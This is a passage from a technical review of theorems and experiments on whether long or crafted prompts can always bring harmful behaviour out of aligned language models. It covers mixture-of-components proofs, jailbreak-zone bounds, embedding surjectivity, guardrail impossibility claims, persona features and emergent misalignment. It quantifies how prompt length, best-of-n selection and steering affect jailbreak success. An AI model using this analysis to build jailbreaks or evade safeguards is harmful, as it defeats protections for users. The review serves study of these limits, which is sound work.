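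A user who can send one long message has no reason to spread it over a conversation in which the model's replies take away some of the evidence. The theorem matters when a service limits the length of each message. It shows that such a limit may not protect the model if the conversation can continue and each message can still add more evidence than the reply takes away. The calculation also assumes that every reply comes from the well-behaved component. Once the ill-behaved component's weight is high, its own replies add evidence in its favour, so the user needs to supply less.

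### Choosing the best of several replies

A developer can also let the model write several replies, score them, and show the user only the best. If every sentence by P₋ is bad, the user sees a bad reply only when all n candidates come from P₋, which has probability w(s)ⁿ. With 100 candidates, a prompt that gives P₋ a weight of 99% would then produce a bad result only 37% of the time. To get a bad result 99% of the time, the user needs a weight of 99.99%, which requires a likelihood ratio about 100 times higher. Each sentence added to the prompt multiplies the ratio, so this takes only (log 100)/β more sentences, or 4.6 when β is 1. For n candidates, Theorem 4 adds log n inside the brackets of Theorem 1's formula.

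Wolf and colleagues state this result under the conditions of Theorem 1, which allow P₋ to write some good sentences. Their proof does not cover that case, because it treats the best of n replies by P₋ as a typical one, although the selection favours any good reply among them. The rude clerk is polite 10% of the time, so ten candidates are all rude with a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, even if the prompt makes it certain that the rude clerk is writing. The average score of the chosen sentence therefore never falls below about +0.3, while the theorem as stated implies scores close to −0.8. The logarithmic bound is correct for γ = −1, when the ill-behaved component never writes anything good. For a component that sometimes does, choosing among many replies can be a strong protection if the scoring is accurate.

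### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

The conditions assume that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt, and that a user can always supply more evidence for that component. Given this, it is unsurprising that enough evidence makes the model behave badly. The theorem's contribution is mainly quantitative. It shows that the component's prior probability matters only through its logarithm, which is one term in a sum, and how system prompts and replies enter that sum.

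The condition on P₋ is stronger than Theorem 1 needs. The proof uses it only once, for a constructed prompt that P₋ could have generated, so P₋ only has to stay ill-behaved when continuing the kind of text it generates. A clerk who writes politely after a polite opening but never calms down in the middle of a rude letter would satisfy this weaker condition. This is more believable than a clerk who is rude after any opening, but the weaker condition does not support the extension to system prompts.

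Even the weaker condition can fail if the writer changes partway through a text. Suppose the rude clerk is now always rude and the polite clerk always polite, but they share letters. After each sentence, the rude clerk passes the letter to the polite one with probability 10%, and the polite clerk passes it back with probability one in a million. If the prompt ends with a rude sentence, the rude clerk wrote it, so the next sentence is rude with probability 90%. Adding more rude sentences to the prompt cannot raise this probability. A ten-sentence reply is therefore rude throughout only 35% of the time.

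The rude clerk eventually gives up every letter, so no component of this model stays ill-behaved with a fixed positive weight, and Theorem 1 does not apply. The strong form is false, because no prompt makes the next sentence rude with a probability above 90%. Yet one rude sentence raises the chance of another from about one in a million to 90%, which would be enough for most attackers. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a dangerous prompt to exist, but a model that fails them can still be easy to prompt into harmful output.

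Wolf and colleagues omit the conditions from the closing summary of their conference slides, where they write that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". A model whose output doesn't depend on its prompt is a counterexample.

### How much does distinguishability matter?

In their appendix on limitations, Wolf and colleagues defend β-distinguishability as the property that lets a user build up evidence. If the components became identical, further sentences would add no evidence for either. They also show that the divergence doesn't need a fixed minimum per sentence. It can shrink with the prompt's length n, like β/n^η for some η between 0 and 1, because the sum of these terms still grows without limit.

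If later sentences add less evidence, the prompt has to be longer. With α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, it needs a total of 17.5 units of log evidence. If every sentence adds one unit, 18 sentences are enough. If the nth sentence adds 1/√n, the user needs 90. If it adds 1/n, which is just outside the range that Wolf and colleagues allow, the total still grows without bound, but reaching 17.5 takes about 22 million sentences, more than any context window in ordinary use can hold. If the evidence shrinks even faster, like 1/n², the total stays below a fixed limit however long the prompt is.

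That last case doesn't help the developer if P₋ stays ill-behaved. Evidence stops accumulating when P₊ starts to predict the same bad sentences as P₋, as in the earlier example of a rude author with a hidden copy in the other component.

A standard argument from learning theory, closely related to the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, removes distinguishability altogether. The model's probability P(s) for any text s is never less than αP₋(s), since P₋ alone contributes that much. The log ratio between P₋(s) and P(s) can therefore never exceed log 1/α, however long the text. Spread over n sentences drawn from P₋, this leaves an average divergence of at most (log 1/α)/n per sentence. At some point in some text of that length, the model's prediction for the next sentence must be at least that close to P₋'s own. Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on differences in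 probability, then gives

B(s) ≤ γ + √(2 (log 1/α)/n)

A prompt of fewer than about 2 (log 1/α)/ε² sentences is therefore enough, with no condition on β. For α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,800 sentences, compared with 18 for β = 1. Distinguishability makes the prompts in Theorem 1 short, but a suitable prompt exists even without it, as long as some component has a fixed prior and stays ill-behaved on its own text.

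Both arguments assume the user can write anything that P₋ could have written, including its bad sentences. In the earlier example of the rude office, rudeness stayed rare because the user could write only the customer's letter, which revealed little about the office. A chatbot also receives its text with markers that separate the user's turns from its own, so rude sentences in a user's message may be strong evidence that the user is rude but weak evidence about the assistant. For such a model, one would have to prove distinguishability for the text users can write, a narrower class than all the text P₋ could produce.

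### Where the two components come from

Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture itself by noting that one can always sort the sources of the training text into two groups. The model's average score is the weighted average of the two groups' scores, so at least one group scores no higher than the model.

This reply shows that some split exists, but not that either part stays ill-behaved. Consider an online forum with many rude threads and some polite ones. Its average score may be negative before any prompt, but after a polite opening the forum's text usually continues politely, so it fails the condition that Wolf and colleagues impose. Dividing the forum into rude and polite threads would help only if rude threads stay rude, and the rude part would have a lower prior than the whole forum. The argument from sources also describes the training text, but a trained network only approximates that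 text, and safety fine-tuning then moves the network away from it. Wolf and colleagues present the mixture as one choice that is convenient to analyse, and leave more realistic descriptions to later work.

### Beyond the next sentence

The score B in these theorems applies only to the first sentence the model writes after the prompt. A user who wants a long harmful text needs more than that. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using paragraphs instead of sentences as the unit of text, which would change the values of α and β but not the proof.

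If the mixture is accurate, the guarantee covers the whole reply, which is more than the theorem states, because the component that generates the first sentence also generates the rest. When the posterior weight of P₋ is 98.5%, the entire reply follows P₋ with that probability, and every sentence in it has an average score close to γ or below. But sentence scores can miss some harmful behaviour. A letter can insult its reader even if each sentence is polite, and a sum of sentence scores would count it as polite. To cover such harm, one has to score the reply as a whole and assume a component that keeps producing replies that are bad as wholes.

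The experiments give some reason to doubt that the same component always writes the whole reply. Wolf and colleagues judged each reply by its first sentence alone, and note that the next sentence could be good or bad, depending on the length of the prompt. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) treat longer pieces of text, rather than single sentences, as the model's basic outputs, and contrast this choice with the earlier theory.

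### Finding the prompt

The proof finds its prompt by sampling from P₋, but nobody can extract P₋ from a real model. Wolf and colleagues reply that any prompt will do, however it is found, if its likelihood ratio is much larger than (1 − α)/α. They sampled prompts from a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly, and report that these prompts worked after a few sentences. The theorem does not guarantee that such a copy will produce a working prompt, because its text might be probable under both components or under neither. The method also requires a model that can be fine-tuned and enough examples of the bad behaviour to train it on.

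## Is there a proof that does not assume a hidden ill-behaved component?

Yes, but the proofs that avoid this assumption have other limitations. Su and colleagues' proof assumes no hidden component, but it does assume that an attacker can already shift the model's answers by a given amount. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) makes neither assumption, but its theorem covers inputs that nobody can type.

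### Concepts and queries

Su and colleagues split a prompt into a concept, which is what the user asks about, and a query, which is how the user asks. For the concept "insults about the mayor's hat", one query might ask for a list of them, and another for a comic scene in which two characters trade them. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. This limit is similar to one in earlier work on image classifiers, in which an attacker may alter a picture only slightly.

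The framework assumes that every sensible prompt has a true distribution of answers, which the model learns to imitate. The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities. Su and colleagues would count any part of a query that made new answers possible as part of the concept. A concept is harmful if the true distribution gives mostly harmful answers, whatever the query.

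Their Theorem 1 concerns pretraining, before any safety fine-tuning. In words, a model that fits its training data well also reproduces the harmful part of those data. The theorem measures the gap between the model's answers and the true ones by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If h is the share of training prompts that have a harmful concept, then

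average gap on harmful prompts ≤ (average gap on the training prompts + ϱ) / h

The term ϱ accounts for the difference between the training prompts and new ones. It shrinks as the number of training prompts grows relative to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

Dividing by h weakens the result considerably. Su and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 2, who labelled about 0.2% of their training documents as harmful, though Su and colleagues consider this figure far too low. They also estimate that a large training set contains more than ten billion distinct prompts. With ten billion prompts and a million parameters, ϱ is about 0.007, so at h = 0.2% the bound is 3.5 even if the model fits its training data perfectly. With a billion parameters it is about 110. The gap can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information about harmful prompts unless h is above 0.7%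 for the smaller model or 22% for the larger one. Models probably do learn the harmful part of their data, but the theorem does not prove this when h is 0.2%.

### The space of possible answers

Theorem 2 concerns the model after safety fine-tuning. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, one rude and two polite. Their probabilities add up to one, so the probabilities any model gives them can be represented as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents a model that always gives one particular answer. With n possible answers, the triangle becomes a simplex, a shape with n corners and n − 1 dimensions.

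The harmful zone of the simplex contains every point at which the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, and the rest is the safe zone. Su and colleagues want p to be very small, because an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer. They define a jailbreak as a query that moves the model's response into the harmful zone. At p = 0.1, a jailbreak only has to raise the probability of a harmful answer to 10%, which is much less than the strong form of the elicitation claim requires.

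The theorem states that an attacker who can move the response a distance ε towards the harmful zone succeeds with probability at least

1 − γₛ (1 − Φ(a + √(n−1) ε))

where, for k harmful answers,

a ≈ (k − 1 − (n−1)p) / √((n−1) p (1−p))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Φ(a) approximates the harmful zone's share of the simplex, and the term √(n−1) ε enlarges the zone to include the points from which the attacker can reach it. Different training runs produce different models and hence different points on the simplex. The number γₛ is the highest density of these points, relative to an even spread, in the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach, so it would be 1 if the points were spread evenly.

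The probability is therefore over training runs, not over prompts or attempts. Any finished model either has a jailbreaking query for this concept or does not, and a bound of 0.85 means that at least 85% of the models that training might produce have one.

The proof compares volumes. Su and colleagues show that the harmful zone's share of the simplex equals the chance of at most k − 1 successes in n − 1 independent trials, each with success probability p. They then calculate how much of the simplex the attacker cannot reach. The share of models in that unreachable part is at most its volume times the highest density there, which gives the bound.

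### A case with 51 rude answers

If there are 1,001 possible answers, 51 of them rude, with p = 0.1 and γₛ = 1, then a is −50/√90, or about −5.3, and √(n−1) is about 31.6. ε is the total size of the changes in the answers' probabilities. Moving five percentage points of probability from polite answers to rude ones gives ε = 0.1, because the five points count once as a loss and once as a gain.

| Attacker's power ε | Bound in the theorem | Bound before the final simplification |
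|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1 |

The last column comes from a longer formula in the proof, which Su and colleagues simplify, losing some accuracy. The formula for a also holds only asymptotically as n grows, because it approximates a binomial distribution with a normal curve. Even in this example, the error is large far from the centre of the curve. The normal curve gives the harmful zone about 70 parts per billion of the simplex, while the exact binomial sum gives about 6 parts per billion.

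An even spread favours no answer over any other, so the rude answers in this example have a total probability of about 51/1,001, or 5%. With so many answers, the total is close to that at nearly every point on the simplex, so the typical model is already rude about 5% of the time. An attacker who can add five percentage points has about a 50% chance of reaching 10%, and one who can add ten always succeeds.

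### What the assumptions carry

Safety fine-tuning is meant to produce something very different from an even spread. Suppose every training run produces a model that gives rude answers to the plain request less than 1% of the time. Such models occupy about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ of the simplex, so the density somewhere in that region must be at least 6 × 10¹⁹ times that of an even spread, and γₛ must be at least that large. At ε = 0.1 the bound is then about −6 × 10¹⁹, which is uninformative because every probability is at least zero. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound when training leaves models scattered across the simplex, but not when it concentrates them on refusals.

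A more basic difficulty is that the proof assumes the attacker's power. Su and colleagues define ε as the furthest that the available queries can move the response towards the harmful zone, and in the proof the attacker can enter the zone from any point within that distance. The framework does not derive ε from the model's training, its design or the length of the prompt. If a model ignores its prompt, ε is zero, and an attacker succeeds only if the plain request already works. Finding ε for a real model would require knowing how far the best query can shift its answers, which is the original question.

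The theorem also assumes that a model still has a positive probability of giving harmful answers after fine-tuning. To support this, Su and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers got harmful answers from fine-tuned models by changing how the models sample words. Su and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty in RLHF and propose a modified objective, E-RLHF.

Survival matters to the theorem because the theorem counts answers. The paper argues that a harmful concept allows more harmful answers than any set of safe answers people could write by hand. But polite refusals also come in many wordings, and the count depends on which wordings one treats as different answers. Counting each of the 950 polite answers in the example as ten variants lowers the bound at ε = 0.2 from 0.85 to practically zero, even though γₛ is still 1 and the model's behaviour has not changed.

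### Comparison with the mixture theorem

The mixture theorem shows that a prompt of bounded length can bring out an ill-behaved component, assuming the component is distinguishable and stays ill-behaved. Su and colleagues assume that harmful answers survive, that models are not too concentrated, and that the attacker has a given power. They conclude that many training runs would produce a model for which some query raises the probability of a harmful answer to p, but they put no limit on the query's length.

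Neither theorem implies the other. An office could answer 5% of ordinary letters rudely and 10% of letters with one peculiar wording, and never do worse. It would meet the standard for a jailbreak at p = 0.1, but it would have no rude clerk whom a longer letter could bring out, and no prompt would make rudeness likely. The office with two clerks meets the mixture theorem's conditions, and opening a letter with four rude sentences brings out the rude clerk. But those sentences may change what the letter is about, and an attacker who must keep the concept fixed could not use them. The mixture theorem also concerns one given model, so it implies nothing about the spread of models that training might produce.

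### Where the attacker's power might come from

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) try to explain the power that the earlier theorem assumes. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can process. Chen and colleagues consider tiny changes to the embeddings of a harmful request, and assume that only some of these changes affect the meaning the model detects. Among the rest, they look for changes that still move the model from refusing towards answering, and call them refusal-escape directions. This is similar to adjusting the query while keeping the concept fixed, but it uses continuous changes instead of new words.

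Chen and colleagues prove that these escape directions are an exact sum of contributions from the parts of the network. One contribution comes from any mismatch between the signal that controls refusal and the signal that carries the harmful meaning. Several contributions vanish only if special conditions hold throughout a region of inputs. To remove the escape directions, the rest of the network must meet those conditions or cancel the contributions while preserving its useful answers. They therefore derive a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness.

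A nonzero direction may still be harmless. If the model stops refusing when some score rises above 0, and the available changes can raise that score only from −10 to −9.9, an escape direction exists but the model still refuses. The proof shows that local weaknesses exist, but not that small steps add up to a jailbreak or that any words correspond to those steps.

### Every output from some embedding

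Jiang and Haghtalab prove a global result. They ask whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output vector is the result of some input vector. Their argument relies on two features of modern transformers, the network design behind most language models. Each layer normalises its input to a limited size before processing it, and then adds the result to the original input. A layer therefore computes

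g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is the normalisation and f is the rest of the layer. The normalised vector is bounded and f is continuous, so the added part is bounded too.

The case of single numbers shows why every output is then possible. Suppose the added part always lies between −5 and 5, and the target output is 100. An input of 90 gives at most 95, and an input of 110 gives at least 105. The output changes continuously with the input, so some input between 90 and 110 gives exactly 100. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a ball into itself maps some point to itself. They apply it to F(x) = y − f(LN(x)), where y is the target. If F(x) = x, then g(x) = y, so x is the required input.

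The same argument covers whole sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is surjective. The argument holds for any continuous f, so safety fine-tuning cannot remove surjectivity by changing the weights.

This leads to a version of the strong form for single tokens. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its final vector b and the token's vector hᵢ. If b is λ times hᵢ, and hᵢ has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector, then raising λ brings the token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. In the earlier three-word example, "stupid" would have a probability of 99.99% if its score were 10 higher than each of the other two. The argument does not assume a mixture, and the attacker's power follows from the network's design.

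Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2, a model from 2019. They found input embeddings that made its last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which cannot have been in its training data. They warn that in copyright cases, a model's ability to produce a sentence does not necessarily show that it learned the sentence.

### Why typed prompts are different

A user types tokens, and each token has a fixed embedding. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems therefore do not directly apply to prompts, and call this limitation "arguably reassuring". Elsewhere they write that an attacker with enough information and computing power can elicit any behaviour, but their proof supports this only for an attacker who controls the embeddings.

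That control matters because, by one of their own bounds, the final vector at each position differs from the input vector there by at most some constant C, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Suppose C is 100 and the longest token embedding has length 10. Then no typed prompt can produce a final vector longer than 110. The argument for single tokens needs λ to grow without limit, but typed prompts limit how large it can get, so even a prompt of unlimited length cannot bring a token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. The highest probability could still be 99.99%, as with a finite context window.

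They use the same bound to show that surjectivity fails once a model feeds its first output vector back in to produce a second, because the second must lie within C of the first. This does not make any text impossible to produce, since many different vectors yield the same word.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) reveals another gap by comparing the number of prompts with the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of up to ten tokens and 10⁹⁴ answers of twenty. Each prompt can make at most one answer more than 50% likely, so for nearly all the answers, no prompt of that length does so. The argument applies to exact strings, not to classes of answers such as rude replies.

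*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that when researchers set a model's internal states directly, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia network, almost surely no real prompt produces exactly the same states. A prompt might still produce the same behaviour through a different state, so the result weakens the inference from embeddings to prompts but does not show that no suitable prompt exists.

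The attacker must also already have the target sentence to find the right embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that an attacker may need to force only a known opening, after which the model supplies the harmful details itself. This is plausible, but surjectivity does not guarantee that the model will go on to write those details.

### Proofs about guardrails

Some recent impossibility theorems concern the guardrails around a model. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concludes that some harmful prompts evade every guardrail. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n" and shows that any checker must fail to prove some true ones. These statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful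 ones without proving anything about program lengths, so the paper's conclusion does not follow.

Even a valid theorem of this type may reveal little about risk. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that there are infinitely many errors, but notes that this result gives no positive lower bound on the average error rate and does not determine how likely an attack is to succeed.

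*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) contains a sounder proof, which was checked with the program Lean. It concerns a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them, leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. If the space of prompts is connected, some prompt exactly at the safety threshold has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave the threshold prompt unchanged too, and it cannot make every prompt strictly safe. The theorem assumes that unsafe prompts exist, so it is not evidence for the elicitation claim. Bhatt and colleagues also state that it does not rule out safety through training. Typed prompts are separate points, so they do not form a connected space. For a finite set of prompts, the paper proves only that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe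 must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which a developer could accept if both were requests for insults.

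## Do real language models behave like a mixture that a prompt reweights?

Real models behave only approximately like such a mixture. When a prompt contains many examples of a behaviour, the average response of several small models closely follows the curve the mixture formula predicts. But nobody has isolated a component with a fixed weight inside a real model, and models fail exact tests of Bayesian updating. Two models trained on the same data also respond to noticeably different jailbreaks. The mixture is a useful approximation for prompts that repeat a behaviour, but there is little evidence that it describes what a model contains.

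### Learning from examples as Bayesian inference

The mixture theorem grew out of research on in-context learning, in which models learn from examples in their prompts. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs how its text develops. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the first two sentences are evidence for the biography concept, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

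A prompt like this is unnatural text. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a jump from "German" to another name is improbable even under the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the examples can still identify the concept if each one supplies enough evidence. For every rival concept, the KL divergences of an example's tokens must add up to more than a fixed penalty for the unnatural joins. If they do, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

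Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic documents of this kind. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, an ability that depended on the hidden concepts in the data. Larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training data equally well, which the theory does not explain. How well a model fits its training text therefore does not determine how it responds to an unusual prompt.

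Wies and colleagues extended the theory to a finite number of examples and to models that have learned the training distribution imperfectly. Their proof requires every task to have a prior above some fixed minimum and the model's next-token probabilities to be nearly correct after every possible context. The second requirement is demanding because training covers only contexts that occur in the data. In support, they cite experiments in which other researchers replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and performance hardly fell, which fits the idea that a prompt mainly identifies a task the model has already learned.

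The Bayesian account predicts that if every sentence adds the same log evidence, the ill-behaved component's weight follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve as the prompt grows. Changing the prior should move this curve without changing its shape, which researchers can test. With β = 1, for example, lowering the prior from one in a million to one in a trillion moves the curve's midpoint from about 14 sentences to about 28, but the weight still takes 4.4 sentences to rise from 10% to 90%.

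### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. They chose the trait "agreeableness" from a public collection of statements sorted by behaviour. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the negative side of the trait and used this copy as a stand-in for P₋. The unmodified model already showed the positive side, so they used it as P₊.

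On text sampled from the ill-behaved copy, the KL divergence between the two models stayed above about 20 per sentence, which gives an estimate of 20 for β. A log ratio of 20 means a sentence is nearly 500 million times as probable under the copy as under the original, so one such sentence would outweigh a prior of one in a million.

In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues gave the unmodified model longer and longer prompts sampled from the copy. According to the theory, the model's predictions should converge on the copy's after about log(1/α)/β sentences. The researchers estimated this length as three sentences by fitting a straight line to the first part of the curve. The share of good replies fell as the prompt grew, and they report that the observed length was similar to the estimate.

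The replies also fell into two kinds, some showing the bad behaviour and others an attempt to avoid it. A mixture of two writers would produce this split, whereas a single writer who became slightly less agreeable with each sentence would produce more replies in between.

The main weakness is that the fine-tuned copy is not a real component of the model. Wolf and colleagues argue that the copy should resemble a real one if the original training data contained similar text. But fine-tuning can make some texts much more probable than they were under any part of the original model.

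A copy with distribution Q is formally a component of the original model P if, for some number M, no text is more than M times as probable under Q as under P. One can then write

P = (1/M) Q + (1 − 1/M) R

where R is a valid probability distribution, because subtracting Q/M from P never leaves a negative probability. The copy's prior is then 1/M. If longer texts keep raising the largest ratio, however, no fixed M exists and the copy has no fixed prior. The average divergences that Wolf and colleagues measured do not determine this largest ratio.

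The fitted numbers are also inconsistent with an exact mixture. On text from a true component, the divergences of successive sentences from the whole model can add up to at most log(1/α). The fitted line starts at log(1/α) and falls to zero after three sentences, passing through two thirds and one third of its starting value, so the sum is twice the limit. Wolf and colleagues warn that they fitted the line to an upper bound, which may not be tight.

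Their two estimates of β also differ. They put log(1/α) between 18 and 30 for the behaviours they tested, so a midpoint of three sentences implies a β between 6 and 10, at most half the direct estimate of 20. This may be partly because they used the unmodified model as P₊ in the first experiment and as the whole mixture in the second. This approximation is reasonable before any prompt, when P₋ has almost no weight, but fails once the prompt gives P₋ substantial weight.

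### A curve that predicts the turning point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) later tested the predicted curve without a fine-tuned copy. It used five sets of questions about personas, including narcissism, psychopathy and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set contains 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for one word cannot be mistaken for the persona.

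The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example questions with answers that matched a persona, then measured the probability of a matching answer to the next question. They also changed the model's internal state directly, a method called activation steering. To find a direction for a persona, they subtracted the model's average internal state on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set. They then added m times this direction to the internal state while the model processed the prompt.

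Their formula for the log odds of a matching answer after N examples is

log odds = b + a m + γ N^(1−d)

Here b represents the prior, the term a m is the effect of steering, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and d measures how quickly the effect of further examples shrinks. If d were zero, each example would add the same amount, as in the simplest version of the mixture theorem. When d is between 0 and 1, later examples add less, as Wolf and colleagues' relaxed condition allows.

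The discount makes a low prior harder for the user to overcome. Suppose that d is 0.5, γ is 2 and b is −10, with no steering. The log odds reach zero when 2√N = 10, so the persona becomes more likely than not after 25 examples. If steering lowers the starting log odds to −20, the user needs 100 examples. Doubling the initial disadvantage therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas with d = 0 it would only double that number.

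Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering towards the persona reduced this number and steering away increased it, as a change of prior should. The results were similar with Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

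These results strongly support the formula for the behaviours tested, but Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether every improbable behaviour has such a curve. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses, and it allows only two options, the persona and its absence. The examples were earlier exchanges in which the assistant had given persona-matching answers, which may be stronger evidence about the assistant than text in the user's turns.

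A single network with no separate components could also produce this sigmoid. With two possible answers, softmax turns the difference between their scores into a sigmoid, so the same curve appears if N examples raise the matching answer's score by an amount proportional to N^(1−d). The fit therefore supports the mixture formula but does not show that the model contains separate components.

### Personas inside the network

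Researchers have also looked for personas in the internal states of models. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one such feature, the "toxic persona". It activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining documents and, among jailbreaks, on prompts that try to change the model's understanding of the assistant's character. Artificially activating the feature made the model misaligned.

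This connects a kind of training text to a persona, and the persona to prompts that bring it out, as we would expect from the mixture account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined the connection in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as subtly bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They compared models trained on harmful data with models trained on harmless data and selected 126 features that had shifted and looked relevant.

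For 25 of the 126 features, strengthening that feature alone made a well-behaved model misaligned. The feature with the largest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Weakening some features lowered the rate in misaligned models to about 1%. Randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent misalignment. Their best rates averaged 0.2% or less in the three models for which Vetter and colleagues report them.

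They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features. They found many passages about villains, along with stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. But the features for sarcasm responded to text on many different topics that shared only a mocking tone. The model makers have not published their training data, so the web documents are a substitute for it. The link between the features and this kind of text is also only a correlation, since the text that activates a feature may not be the text that created it.

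Training on the retrieved documents did not reproduce the misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on invented questions and answers based on the same documents raised the rate to 10.4%, with fewer than a tenth of answers incoherent. If harmful training only gave more weight to villainous sources, we would expect training on text from those sources to cause misalignment too. The format may explain the difference, since the documents were not written as an assistant's replies. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that synthetic replies do this more efficiently.

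The features also differ from a mixture's components in that several can be active at once, at different strengths, whereas each text from a mixture comes from a single component. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features led to different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt, including grandiose declarations and rigid rules about gender. One could group these features under P₋ only if the group stays ill-behaved as their relative strengths change. To the extent that features add to tokens' scores, they multiply the tokens' probabilities. This is closer to Lee and colleagues' theory, which multiplies characters' distributions, than to a weighted sum.

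Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, isolate personas without any training. They use small datasets to find the patterns of activity associated with each persona. For opposites such as introvert and extrovert, they identify the parameters most responsible for the difference and use these to prune the network. The resulting subnetwork uses only the model's existing parameters, so it may be a better stand-in for P₋ than a fine-tuned copy. But unlike a component, which is a part of the model's probability, a subnetwork is a part of its parameters. Removing parameters can make some text far more probable than it was in the full model, so a subnetwork need not have any useful prior.

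### The martingale test

The strictest tests check whether models update their predictions as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model has read 50 letters from an office, 15 of them rude, and their order carries no information. Its probability that letter 51 is rude should equal its probability that letter 60 is rude, averaged over everything it might write for letters 51 to 59, because the model learns nothing new about the office from letters it writes itself. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property, and every Bayesian model of such data has it.

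*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this property on models from 2020 to 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT. The models had to continue a series of simulated coin flips, draws from a bell curve, or invented patient records. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range for the next 25 but often drifted outside it over the next 100. With the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

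Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They note that small errors would accumulate over a long series. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the correct procedure at each step would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They therefore concentrated on short series, and they used only simple artificial data.

A model can fail this test and still be a mixture. The property applies to next-item predictions only if the order of the items carries no information, and the components of a mixture need not produce such text. Drift still matters for the mixture theorem, because if a model starts to continue a rude series and then returns to politeness, its rude component has not stayed ill-behaved.

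In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models are not exactly Bayesian and measure the difference. After 256 random symbols, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models differed from the Bayesian ones by only 0.011 to 0.039 bits. A difference of 0.02 bits means the model gives the next symbol, on average, about 1.4% less probability than the Bayesian prediction does. After fewer symbols, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, which give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

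Exact Bayesian predictions for such data would not depend on the order of the examples, but the models' predictions did. Chlon and colleagues traced much of this effect to positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's position. When they restarted the position count at each example, the variation due to order fell by a factor of about 21. Small networks they trained without positional encoding showed no order effect beyond rounding error.

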